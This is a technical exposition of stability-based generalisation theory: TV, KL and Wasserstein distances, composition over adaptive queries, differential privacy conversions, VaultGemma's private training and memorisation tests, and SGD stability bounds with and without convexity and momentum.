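Take n = 1,000 and σ = 0.01. Replacing one record moves an average by at most δ = 1/n = 0.001, so the output distributions on neighbouring datasets are two bell curves of the same width, with centres at most 0.001 apart. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the three distances at the largest shift are

TV = 2Φ(δ/(2σ)) − 1 ≈ 0.040

KL = δ²/(2σ²) = 0.005

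W₁ = δ = 0.001

The two curves cross halfway between their centres, and the TV formula comes from the event that the answer falls on one side of the crossing. Sorrell (2025), in *Theory of Replicable ML Lecture 12*, avoids Φ by replacing the curve with its peak height, which gives the bound 1/(√(2π)·nσ). Here the bound and the exact value agree to three decimal places. TV and KL have the same values as for the averages 4 and 5 with noise of standard deviation 10, because the shift is again a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Pinsker's inequality therefore gives the same TV bound, 0.05. W₁ is δ, because shifting every answer by δ is a coupling with an average distance of δ, and no coupling can have an average distance smaller than the difference between the two centres.

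Less noise makes the answers more precise, but TV and KL rise.

| Noise σ | TV | KL | TV bound from Pinsker | W₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | almost 1 | 50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.001 |

If people use the answer only as a number, W₁ is a good measure of how much one record matters, which is a thousandth with or without noise. But an analyst can also use the answer to choose the next question. Ligett and Shenfeld (2019), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, point out that an accurate answer could encode the whole sample in its low-order digits, and the analyst could then choose later questions that overfit as much as they liked.

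As with rounding, a later step can magnify a tiny difference, and this can happen with only two questions. Suppose the analyst picks a threshold midway between the two possible averages. If the first answer is above the threshold, the second question assigns every record the value 1, and otherwise it assigns every record the value 0. Without noise, the second answer is 1 on one dataset and 0 on its neighbour, so W₁ rises from 0.001 for the first answer to 1 for the second. With noise of 0.01, the probability that the first answer is above the threshold differs by 0.040 between the two datasets, so W₁ for the second answer is 0.040, which equals the TV distance for the first.

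### A hundred answers

Fix two neighbouring datasets, and let P and Q be the distributions of the transcript on each. The analyst sees only the answers, so after the same history h the next question is the same on both datasets. (If the analyst makes random choices, include them in h.) Suppose the next answer a has TV distance at most ε on the two datasets, whatever the question. Adding and subtracting P(h)Q(a|h) gives

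P(h)P(a|h) − Q(h)Q(a|h) = P(h)[P(a|h) − Q(a|h)] + Q(a|h)[P(h) − Q(h)]

We take absolute values, sum over all histories and answers, and halve the result. The first term contributes the average TV distance of the next answer, which is at most ε. The second contributes the TV distance between the histories, because Q(a|h) sums to 1 over a. Each answer therefore adds at most ε, so k answers are TV-stable with parameter kε. *Theory of Replicable ML Lecture 15* (Sorrell, 2025) uses this induction. For 100 answers, the bound is 100 × 0.040 = 4, which is vacuous because TV distance never exceeds 1.

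For KL, the logarithm of a product is a sum:

ln [P(h)P(a|h) / (Q(h)Q(a|h))] = ln [P(h)/Q(h)] + ln [P(a|h)/Q(a|h)]

Averaging both sides under P gives the chain rule for KL. If each answer adds at most 2ε², then k answers add at most 2kε² = 2(ε√k)², so the transcript is KL-stable with parameter ε√k. In the example, ε is 0.05, the total divergence is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, and Pinsker's inequality gives a TV bound of 0.5.

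The true TV distance is about 0.38 in the worst case, where the replaced record goes from 0 to 1 on all 100 questions. Each answer's mean then shifts by 0.001, so the two transcript distributions are 100-dimensional Gaussians whose centres are 0.001 × √100 = 0.01 apart. This distance is one standard deviation, which gives a TV distance of 2Φ(½) − 1 ≈ 0.383.

Choosing the questions adaptively cannot make the TV distance any larger. The answers can be simulated from 100 independent normal draws Yᵢ with standard deviation σ, whose mean is 0 on the first dataset and 0.001 on the second. If the average for question i is m on the first dataset and m + 0.001c on the second, with c between −1 and 1, then m + cYᵢ plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance (1 − c²)σ² has the same distribution as the mechanism's answer on both datasets. Any adaptive transcript can therefore be produced by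 post-processing the same 100 draws, which never increases TV.

The problem is adding up TV distances, not TV itself. For a single answer, the logarithm of the ratio P/Q has mean 0.005 and standard deviation 0.1. Each answer is weak evidence that points to the wrong dataset almost as often as to the right one, so over 100 answers most of this evidence cancels. The linear rule allows for the case where nothing cancels. The rule is nearly exact for a mechanism that reveals the replaced record with probability ε at each answer, because the probability of at least one revelation in k answers is close to kε when kε is small.

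Both rules require a single-answer bound that holds for every dataset, not just on average over datasets drawn from D. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* notes that a KL condition averaged over datasets does not add up across answers when each question can depend on earlier ones. For example, suppose a mechanism correctly reports whether the data contain a given rare record. For any record fixed in advance, the average sensitivity is tiny. But an analyst who has learned one of the records from an earlier answer can ask about that record, and the sensitivity is then large. The paper's own condition applies to each possible dataset separately and averages only over which record is removed, and it does add up over adaptive answers.

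### From stability to accuracy

A small TV distance between transcripts helps keep the answers close to their population values. Suppose the whole transcript is TV-stable with parameter α/4. Bassily and colleagues prove that if the largest distance between any answer and its sample value is at most α/2 on average, then the largest distance between any answer and its population value is at most α on average.

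The theorem allows a question to be any function of the whole sample that changes by at most 1/n when one record changes, not just an average over records. One example is the error rate of the best decision tree of a given size. The replace-one identity doesn't apply directly to functions this general, so the proof replaces the sample one element at a time.

Let S′ be a second, independent sample, and let Sˡ be S with its first l records replaced by those of S′, so that S⁰ = S and Sⁿ = S′. Suppose an ε-TV-stable algorithm looks at S and picks a question q. Because q had no access to S′, the expected value of q(S′) is the expected population value. The expected difference between population and sample is therefore

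E[q(S′) − q(S)] = Σ E[q(Sˡ) − q(Sˡ⁻¹)], summed over l from 1 to n

In each term, the datasets Sˡ and Sˡ⁻¹ differ only in record l. If we take the value of q with some fixed record in position l and subtract it from both values, their difference stays the same, but each result lies between −1/n and 1/n.

Swapping S and Sˡ doesn't change their joint distribution, so picking the question from S and evaluating it on Sˡ is equivalent to picking it from Sˡ and evaluating it on S. The same holds for Sˡ⁻¹. After both swaps, both evaluations use S, and the datasets used to pick the question differ by one record. TV-stability limits the effect of that difference to ε times the range, which is 2ε/n. Summing the n terms gives a bound of 2ε.

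This handles one question, but an analyst asks k of them and the theorem concerns the worst answer. Bassily and colleagues imagine a *monitor*, an algorithm that takes D and the finished transcript as input and picks the question with the largest error. If the answer was too low, the monitor reverses the sign of the question so that the error is positive. Nobody could run the monitor, since D is unknown, but it uses the sample only through the transcript. It is therefore a post-processing of the transcript, with the same parameter ε. With ε = α/4, the sample value of the chosen question exceeds its population value by at most α/2 on average. Its answer exceeds the sample value by at most α/2, which gives α in total.

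For questions that are averages of values in [0,1], the replace-one identity improves 2ε to ε. The expected largest error is then at most the expected largest noise draw plus the TV distance of the transcript. In the running example, the largest of 100 noise draws is about 0.027, so the bound is 0.41 with the exact TV and 0.53 with the KL bound. These guarantees are poor, since always answering 0.5 would keep every error to at most 0.5. They are also well above the majority-vote analyst's error of about 0.08, which remains because noise of 0.01 reduces the sample average of the final rule only from 0.60 to about 0.58.

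More noise gives a better guarantee. At σ = 0.043 the largest noise draw and the KL bound contribute about 0.12 each, and the expected largest error is at most 0.23. Splitting the 1,000 records into 100 groups of ten, one for each question, gives an expected largest error of about 0.41 on evenly balanced yes/no questions.

### How many records k questions need

To answer all k questions to within α, the noise can be no larger than about α, ignoring logarithms. Set σ = α and require the TV distance of the transcript to be at most about α. Without the constants, the two composition rules give

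adding TV: k/(nα) ≤ α, so n ≥ k/α²

adding KL: √k/(nα) ≤ α, so n ≥ √k/α²

Exact averages can already answer k questions to accuracy α with a sample size n of order k/α², so adding TV distances would suggest that the noise doesn't help. A KL analysis shows that, with noise, the number of questions a sample can support at a fixed accuracy can grow roughly like n² instead of n.

Sorrell also uses TV-stability for a stronger claim, that for almost every sample the gap is small when averaged over the noise. The number of records this argument requires grows with k², because a TV bound of ε still allows the gap to vary a lot between samples. With differential privacy, the number grows as √k/α², and the guarantee holds with high probability. Shenfeld and Ligett (2021), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, caution that the guarantees from differential privacy beat simple splitting only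 when the dataset is very large.

The noise can also depend on the question. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* scales the noise to the spread of the sample's values, subject to a small minimum, and uses KL divergence alone to prove a guarantee that holds on average. The error bound is proportional to the question's standard deviation, which is about 0.1 for a trait that 1 per cent of people have and 0.5 for a trait that half of them have. For a large enough sample, the bound is therefore about five times as tight for the rare trait. Shenfeld and Ligett prove a high-probability guarantee that also scales with the variance.

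### The best known bounds

For years the best upper bound on the number of records needed was √k/α² and the best lower bound was √k/α. Bassily and colleagues called the gap significant in the 2021 journal version of their paper. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, explain that the number depends on whether the mechanism's answers must be close to the sample averages as well as to the population values. If they must, √k/α² records are necessary, by a 2018 result of Nissim and co-authors. This result covers noisy averages with noise of about α, so the KL analysis of them is the best possible, up to logarithms.

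A mechanism that only has to match the population can ignore the sample average. Lyu and Talwar described extending the higher lower bound to these mechanisms as an important open question. In November 2026, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues) instead closed the gap with a better mechanism, whose proof was verified in Lean. It needs only √k/α + 1/α² records, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound because even a single question needs about 1/α² records. An earlier mechanism by Lyu, used in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026), had achieved √k/α only for samples of at least about 1/α⁴ records.

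The table compares the methods for 10,000 questions and an accuracy of 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Records needed | For k = 10,000 and α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact averages, questions fixed in advance | 1/α² | 10,000 |
| Exact averages, adaptive questions | k/α² | 100 million |
| Noisy averages, adding TV | k/α² | 100 million |
| Noisy averages, adding KL | √k/α² | 1 million |
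| Mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues | √k/α + 1/α² | 20,000 |
| Lower bound for any mechanism | √k/α + 1/α² | 20,000 |

The new mechanism divides the sample into blocks and answers each question with a weighted average over the first block, plus noise. For each question, it also compares the averages of successive blocks. When two averages differ by more than a small threshold, it adjusts the weights to bring them closer, then starts comparing again from the first block. The last block always keeps equal weights and serves as a fixed reference. Gribelyuk and colleagues use differential privacy to show that some nearly equal weights would make the block's answers accurate for all k questions. These weights are unknown, but every correction moves the current weights closer to them, which limits the number of corrections. Blocks nearer the last one need fewer corrections and so reveal less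 about their data. Only the first block has to release k noisy answers, which accounts for the √k/α.

This result concerns growth rates, and its constants are very large. With the values in the table, the proof as written requires more than 10¹⁵ records per block. By comparison, the KL bound on the expected largest error for noisy averages needs about 8 million records in total, constants included.

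A sample can answer more questions if the mechanism is given a finite set X that contains every possible record. In that case, Gribelyuk and colleagues replace √k/α by √(log|X|)/α² whenever that is smaller, so the number of records needed grows only with powers of log k. For records with 100 yes/no fields, √(log|X|) is about 8, but the known methods take a lot of computing time because they must handle all 2¹⁰⁰ possible records. The error can also be smaller when the questions are related. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) improves the usual error of k^(1/4)/√n by replacing √k with a norm of the table of questions, which is at most √k and can be much smaller when the questions overlap.

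All the mechanisms that reach k ≈ n² without special assumptions rely on random noise. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that randomness is necessary against an analyst with unlimited computing power, since every deterministic mechanism then makes an error above 0.1 within about n log n questions. In the basic version of the attack, the analyst lists all datasets consistent with the answers so far and looks for a question to which any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of them. Once only the true sample remains, the analyst can ask a question on which sample and population disagree. Giving the mechanism b truly random bits only delays failure to about n log n + b questions. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, a deterministic mechanism can extract a few random bits from its own data and stretch them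 into pseudorandom noise, which again allows about n² questions.

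## Learners with a small chance of revealing their data

Noisy averages depend little on any single record because noise is added to every answer. A learner can have the same low sensitivity because it rarely uses its data at all. For example, a learner might return its training set as a lookup table with probability 0.01 and otherwise return a constant predictor, which gives every input the same fixed label. The table returns the stored label for each training example and "unknown" for any other input, which counts as an error. If inputs never repeat, the table makes no errors on the training data and errs on every new example, so its generalisation gap is 1, the largest possible for a loss between 0 and 1. The constant predictor does not depend on the data, so its expected gap is 0, and the learner's expected gap is 0.01.

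On two neighbouring datasets, this occasional memoriser returns the same constant predictor with probability 0.99 and a different table for each dataset with probability 0.01. The TV distance is 0.01, so the TV bound on the expected gap is exact. The KL divergence is infinite because A(S′) never returns the table for S. The Wasserstein bound is also exact if the distance between two tables is the fraction of entries on which they differ and the constant predictor is at distance 1 from every table. W₁ is then 0.01/n, and the Lipschitz constant is n because changing one entry can change the loss by 1, so their product is again 0.01.

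Mutual information does no better than KL. With continuous inputs, even the mutual information between the model and a single example is infinite. If each example is instead drawn uniformly from a million possible values, I(S;W) is 0.01 × n × ln(10⁶), or about 0.14n. Xu and Raginsky's bound is then 0.26 for any dataset size, which is 26 times the true expected gap.

Requiring a small KL divergence therefore rules out a learner that generalises well on average but overfits completely in one run out of a hundred, while requiring a small TV distance allows it. If 100 teams use this learner, each on its own data, the chance that at least one of them gets a lookup table is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. TV does not distinguish this learner from one that adds noise in every run, which can have the same TV distance of 0.01 and almost never have a large generalisation gap.

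### Differential privacy and its conversions

Differential privacy uses one number for typical sensitivity and another for rare disclosures. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the idea in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every event E,

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε P(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ

Differential privacy is called *pure* when δ = 0 and *approximate* when δ > 0. Ghazi and Issa (2023) point out in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* that when ε = 0, the condition is TV-stability with parameter δ. The occasional memoriser meets the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. It is not purely private for any ε, because multiplying a probability of 0 by e^ε cannot give 0.01.

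The *privacy loss* of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities on the two datasets, and KL divergence is the average privacy loss. Pure privacy keeps the loss of every output between −ε and ε, so KL is finite. Approximate privacy doesn't bound the loss of every output, so KL can be infinite. *Lecture 10* (Smith, 2025) describes an algorithm that releases each person's record with probability δ. On two datasets that differ in one person's record, the privacy loss is infinite when the algorithm releases that record and 0 otherwise, so the average is infinite for any δ > 0.

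Smith also explains how to find the worst case. Fix two neighbouring datasets and imagine a device that holds one of them. With probability δ the device announces which one it holds, with certainty. Otherwise it names a dataset, and the name is right with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). For any (ε, δ)-private algorithm, one can generate the algorithm's output on these two datasets from the device's answer alone, without looking at the data again. Post-processing never increases TV or KL, so the device's own values are upper bounds for every private algorithm:

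pure privacy: TV ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) and KL ≤ ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

approximate privacy: TV ≤ δ + (1 − δ)(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), with no bound on KL

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the same TV formula from the errors an observer must make when guessing which dataset the algorithm used. The table gives the bounds for pure privacy.

| ε | Largest TV | Largest KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
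| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 4.93 |

Sorrell proves a simpler bound for pure differential privacy, TV ≤ ½(e^ε − 1). It is nearly as tight when ε is small (0.053 at ε = 0.1), but at ε = 2 it is 3.2, which is useless because TV never exceeds 1.

When δ is above zero, the KL divergence can be infinite or finite. For example, it is 0.005 for a single answer from the previous section, with 1,000 records and noise of 0.01. That answer isn't purely private for any ε, because the ratio of two shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails. But outputs with large ratios are so rare that the answer is (0.5, δ)-private with δ of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. A pair (ε, δ) therefore doesn't determine whether the rare outputs reveal a record completely or only give somewhat stronger evidence than usual. Smith notes that, apart from an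 event of probability at most δ, the average privacy loss is roughly ε².

The TV formula can also be loose for a particular algorithm. A standard way to achieve pure privacy is to add Laplace noise. Ghazi and Issa calculate the TV of this method as 1 − e^(−ε/2), which is 0.63 at ε = 2, while the formula gives 0.76. They recommend tracking an algorithm's TV alongside ε and δ.

### From average gaps to rare failures

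The *transfer theorem* of Bassily and colleagues turns privacy into a high-probability guarantee for adaptive questions that are averages over records. If the transcript is (α/64, αβ/32)-private and all answers are within α/8 of their sample values with probability at least 1 − αβ/16, then all answers are within α of their population values with probability at least 1 − β. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, ε has to be about 0.0016 and δ about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Reducing β to 10⁻⁶ reduces δ to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and leaves ε unchanged.

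The monitor in the previous section watched a single run, which was enough for a guarantee on average. The monitor in this proof watches T = 1/β independent runs, each on its own sample, and returns the question with the largest error and the number of the run it came from. Changing one record affects only one run, so this monitor's output is as private as the transcript of a single run.

Suppose the theorem is false, and each run fails with a probability greater than β. Then the probability that at least one of the T runs fails is more than 1/2, just as at least one of the 100 teams probably gets a lookup table. The observer finds that failure, so the largest error is at least α/2 on average. At most α/4 of this can come from the difference between answers and sample values. The sample value and the population value of the chosen question therefore differ by at least α/4 on average, which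 the proof shows is impossible under privacy.

Let q be the chosen question, t the number of the chosen run, x_{m,i} the i-th record in the sample of run m, and x′ a fresh record. For each run, privacy allows us to replace x_{m,i} in the sample by x′, at the cost of a factor e^ε and an added δ. After exchanging the names of the two records, as in the replace-one identity, we get

E[q(x_{t,i})] = Σ E[1{t = m} q(x_{m,i})] ≤ Σ (e^ε E[1{t = m} q(x′)] + δ) = e^ε E[q(D)] + Tδ

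The sums are over the T runs, and 1{t = m} is 1 if the observer chose run m and 0 otherwise. Since q(D) is at most 1, the sample value exceeds the population value by at most e^ε − 1 + Tδ on average. With the theorem's values of ε and δ, this bound is about 3α/64, well below α/4. The same argument works in the other direction.

This calculation also shows why only δ has to shrink as the number of runs grows. The factor e^ε multiplies a term that is small whenever the observer is unlikely to choose run m. Because the observer chooses exactly one run, these terms add up to a single E[q(D)]. Each run also adds a full δ, however unlikely the observer is to choose it, so the sum contains δ T times.

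A TV guarantee of η is purely additive. It allows the same absolute change in every run, however unlikely the observer is to choose that run, so the total over T runs is Tη. For 1,000 runs of an algorithm with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the privacy bound on the average difference is 0.011. The algorithm's TV distance is at most 0.005, but multiplying that by 1,000 gives a vacuous bound of 5. This weakness comes from TV-stability itself, not just from the proof. With 100 runs of the occasional memoriser, an observer who looks for a lookup table finds one 63 per cent of the time, so the expected gap of the chosen run is 0.63.

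Shrinking δ also requires much less extra noise than shrinking ε by the same factor. In the standard recipe for adding normally distributed noise, which Smith uses, the standard deviation is proportional to √(ln(1/δ))/ε. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² therefore takes 41 per cent more noise, whereas dividing ε by a million takes a million times as much.

For an algorithm that outputs a single question, Bassily and colleagues prove a version that doesn't require accurate answers. If ε is below 1/3, δ is below ε/4 and n is at least ln(4ε/δ)/ε², then the question's sample and population values differ by 18ε or more with probability less than δ/ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹², the theorem requires about 244,000 records and keeps the difference below 0.18 except with probability less than 10⁻¹⁰. The constant 18 makes the theorem useful only when ε is quite small.

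The failure probability is δ/ε, not δ, and a variant of the memoriser shows why. Suppose the algorithm splits its data into ten equal blocks and releases each block independently with probability 0.01. One record affects only one block, so TV is still 0.01. The fraction of records that appear in a released block has a population value of 0 if records never repeat, and its sample value averages 0.01. But the algorithm releases at least one block in 9.6 per cent of runs, and in those runs the sample value is at least 0.1. Bassily and colleagues use this construction to prove that their failure probability is the best possible, up to constants.

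### Bounds from 2026

Pure privacy gives a high-probability bound more directly. Replacing all n examples one after another changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(nε). For a model chosen independently of the data, and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a gap of at least η by 2e^(−2nη²). For the trained model, the probability is therefore at most 2e^(nε − 2nη²). With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 or more has a probability below 10⁻⁴³, but for a gap of 0.07 the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative.

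Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, improve this bound when there are only m possible examples and their order in the dataset doesn't matter. Many datasets then contain the same examples in the same numbers, and private algorithms give similar outputs on datasets with similar counts. For ε between 1/n and 1, the term nε in the exponent becomes (m − 1) ln(e(nε + 1)). In the example with 10,000 examples, this lowers the term from 100 to 5.6 when m is 2, and a gap of 0.03 then has a probability below one in 100,000. However, the method needs very simple data, since with these values of n and ε it improves on nε only if m is at most 18.

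The same paper tightens an older bound on the average gap that also relies on counting. At ε = 1, with 1,000 examples and two possible values, the older bound is 0.063. The TV formula gives 0.46, because it is based on one pair of neighbouring datasets and doesn't use the fact that there are few distinct datasets. The new bound improves on the older one most when ε is small and the data can take many values. *Privacy Implies Stability* (Dasgupta, Warsi and Hayashi, 2026) extends this kind of argument to quantum learning algorithms. It recovers the older bound under pure privacy and works out how much a positive δ adds to it.

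Approximate privacy is harder to handle when the comparison involves the whole dataset. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, compare the joint distribution of data and model with the distribution they would have if independent. They find that only one of the measures they consider has an explicit, finite and non-trivial bound in terms of ε and δ when δ is positive. This is the *hockey-stick divergence*,

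E_γ(P‖Q) = max over events E of P(E) − γQ(E)

When γ = 1, E_γ is the TV distance. When γ = e^ε, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-private exactly when the E_γ between its output distributions on every pair of neighbouring datasets is at most δ, in both orders.

This finding is consistent with the TV formula above because that formula compares neighbouring datasets. Suppose the data are 10,000 fair coin flips, and an algorithm reports each flip correctly with probability 0.525 and wrongly otherwise. The algorithm is purely private with ε = 0.1, and the TV distance between its outputs on neighbouring datasets is only 0.05. But the report agrees with its own dataset on about 5,250 flips and with an independent dataset on about 5,000, a difference of five standard deviations. The small amounts of evidence about each record add up, so the TV distance between the joint distribution of data and report and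 the product of their marginals is about 0.99. A hockey-stick divergence with a large γ does not register this evidence until the ratio of probabilities exceeds γ.

Liu, Fan and Gündüz use this divergence to derive a high-probability bound for ε up to ½. The bound covers unbounded sub-Gaussian losses, but its failure probability includes a term of order n√(δ/ε). For ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻¹² and n = 250,000 examples, this term is 2.5 times an unspecified constant, so the bound is vacuous unless the constant is small. With the same values and a loss between 0 and 1, Bassily and colleagues' 2015 theorem gives a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

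### A privately trained language model

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it trained privately from the start. Each training example was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each of 100,000 steps, the training program limited how much any one example could contribute to the update and added normally distributed noise. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for all the steps combined.

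At ε = 2 the TV formula gives 0.76. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate in predicting the next token, a bound of this size barely limits the generalisation gap. Strictly, the bound is even weaker, because Google defines neighbouring datasets by blanking out one sequence's contribution instead of replacing the sequence. A replacement takes two such changes, which doubles ε to 4 and raises the TV bound to 0.96. The high-probability theorem of Bassily and colleagues doesn't apply, because it requires ε below 1/3.

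The published training settings give a much better bound than the published ε and δ. The dataset of 13 trillion tokens contains about 13 billion sequences, and each random batch has about 518,000 of them, so a given sequence is in a given batch with probability p ≈ 0.00004. The noise has a standard deviation s of 0.614 times the largest contribution one sequence can make. Each step adds a KL divergence of at most p²(e^(1/s²) − 1), and the chain rule bounds the total over all steps by about 0.0022. By Pinsker's inequality, blanking out one sequence changes the output distribution by at most 0.033 in TV, and replacing it by at most 0.07. If the sequences are independent draws, the expected gap is also at most 0.07. The bound from ε and δ is much looser because ε = 2 has to hold for all but the rarest outputs, while TV depends mostly on typical ones.

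The sequences are not quite independent, though. The training program splits long documents into several sequences, and it can sample a document up to seven times. The privacy guarantee treats each copy as a separate example. For a text that appears in seven sequences, ε is effectively 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it has essentially not learned a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain.

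Tests of memorisation fit this description. Google took about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. No continuation matched the original exactly or came within 10 per cent of it. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, used about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained without differential privacy. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check which passages it contained.

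Training with privacy protection also made the model less accurate. VaultGemma scores 11 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, scores 40 per cent. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

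## Gradient descent without added noise

VaultGemma's training program added noise at every step, but most training adds none. In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats one update,

w ← w − α∇ℓ(w, z)

where z is a training example, α is the step size, and the gradient ∇ℓ(w, z) points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. If the starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed, so are the final weights. Changing one example then almost always changes them, if only in the tenth decimal place. As with other deterministic algorithms, TV is then 1 and KL is infinite, and only W₁ reflects how small the change is.

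Randomizing the order of the examples barely helps, because the final weights from one dataset rarely match those from its neighbour exactly under any order. The exception is a run that never uses the changed example. If each step picks one of the n examples at random, T steps all miss the changed one with probability (1 − 1/n)^T, so TV is at most T/n. This bound is small only when training stops long before it has used most of the data, and KL is infinite even then.

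### Running the training twice with the same random choices

Any coupling gives an upper bound on W₁. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer couple a run on S with a run on a neighbouring dataset S′ by giving both the same starting weights and the same random sequence of positions. The proof tracks the distance δ between the two runs' weights. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, call an algorithm argument-stable if the average final distance is small for all neighbouring datasets.

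The loss on each example must be convex, L-Lipschitz (so no gradient is longer than L) and β-smooth (so moving the weights by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr).

At most steps both runs use the same example. Let g and g′ be its gradients at the two current weight vectors w and w′. After the update, the squared distance is

δ² − 2α⟨w − w′, g − g′⟩ + α²|g − g′|²

For a convex, β-smooth loss, the inner product ⟨w − w′, g − g′⟩ is at least |g − g′|²/β. The distance therefore cannot grow if α ≤ 2/β. When the runs reach the position where the datasets differ, each run moves by at most αL, so δ grows by at most 2αL. With random picks this happens with probability 1/n at each step, which gives

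W₁ ≤ 2αLT/n and expected gap ≤ L × W₁ ≤ 2αL²T/n

Logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1 satisfies the assumptions with L = 1 and β = ¼. For one pass over 50,000 examples with step size 0.01, both bounds are 0.02. In a shuffled pass, the examples used by the two runs differ at exactly one step, so the distance between their weights never exceeds 2αL = 0.02, whatever the order. More data therefore doesn't improve the one-pass bound unless the step size also shrinks. Ten passes give a bound of 0.2. Averaging the weights over all steps, instead of using the final weights, roughly halves the bound.

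Smaller steps tighten the bound but slow down learning. The paper combines both effects in a bound for averaged weights. If training starts at distance 1 from the best weights for the training data, the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest achievable training loss by at most 1/(2αT) + αL²/2 + αL²T/n. For one pass over the 50,000 examples, the step size that minimizes this bound is about 0.0026, which gives a bound of 0.008.

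If the loss is strongly convex, the bound on the gap does not grow with the number of training steps. A loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, and adding (γ/2)|w|² to a convex loss gives it this property. Each shared step then shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − αγ, so the effect of the changed example fades. The bound becomes 2L²/(γn), which is 0.004 for γ = 0.01 in the example.

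All these bounds assume that the stopping time was fixed in advance. If someone picks a checkpoint after looking at many, the bound has to cover the largest gap among them. Tuci and colleagues bound this gap with a stability parameter that adds up the sensitivities of the individual checkpoints. For ten checkpoints near the end of the pass, the parameter is about 0.2, compared with 0.02 for a single checkpoint.

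### Without convexity

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a shared step can increase the distance by a factor of 1 + αβ. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, 50,000 steps could multiply an early difference by 10²¹⁶.

*Train faster, generalize better* still obtains a bound, by using steps that shrink as c/t and the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it reaches the changed example. Until then the two runs are identical, and by the time they separate the steps are small. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

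(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1))

With c = L = 1 and one pass over 50,000 examples, this is 0.013 for β = 1, 0.44 for β = 10 and 0.91 for β = 100. The shrinking steps are a severe restriction because 50,000 steps of size 1/t add up to about 11, compared with 500 for a constant step size of 0.01. The argument also fails for full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step. If full-batch gradient descent starts near a ridge between two valleys of the loss, changing one example can change which valley it ends in.

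In practice the distance grows much more slowly than the worst case allows. The paper's experiments compared pairs of image and language networks trained with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between their weights grew less than linearly with the number of steps, and it rose and fell with the gap between training and test error. On ImageNet, placing the changed example at the start of each pass made the distance grow considerably faster than placing it at the end.

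### With momentum

Most training also uses momentum, which replaces the latest gradient in the update with a decaying sum of all gradients so far. If each step multiplies the old sum by μ = 0.9, every gradient, including that of a changed example, eventually counts 1/(1 − μ) = 10 times as much. Hardt, Recht and Singer suspected that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalisation.

Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, prove that momentum does limited damage to stability when losses are convex, smooth and non-negative. At the same small step size, momentum increases their bound on the root-mean-square distance between the runs by a factor of order 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2), or about 32 for μ = 0.9. Much of this increase comes from momentum's larger effective steps, and dividing the step size by 10 compensates for them. For equal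 training losses, the bound with momentum is then about 5 times the bound without it after one pass, and only 3 per cent larger after 1,000 passes.

This is an average over random datasets, and the worst-case sensitivity can be much higher. Lei and colleagues cite a convex problem, constructed by Attia and Koren, on which the sensitivity of full-batch gradient descent with Nesterov's momentum (where μ rises towards 1) grows exponentially with the number of steps.

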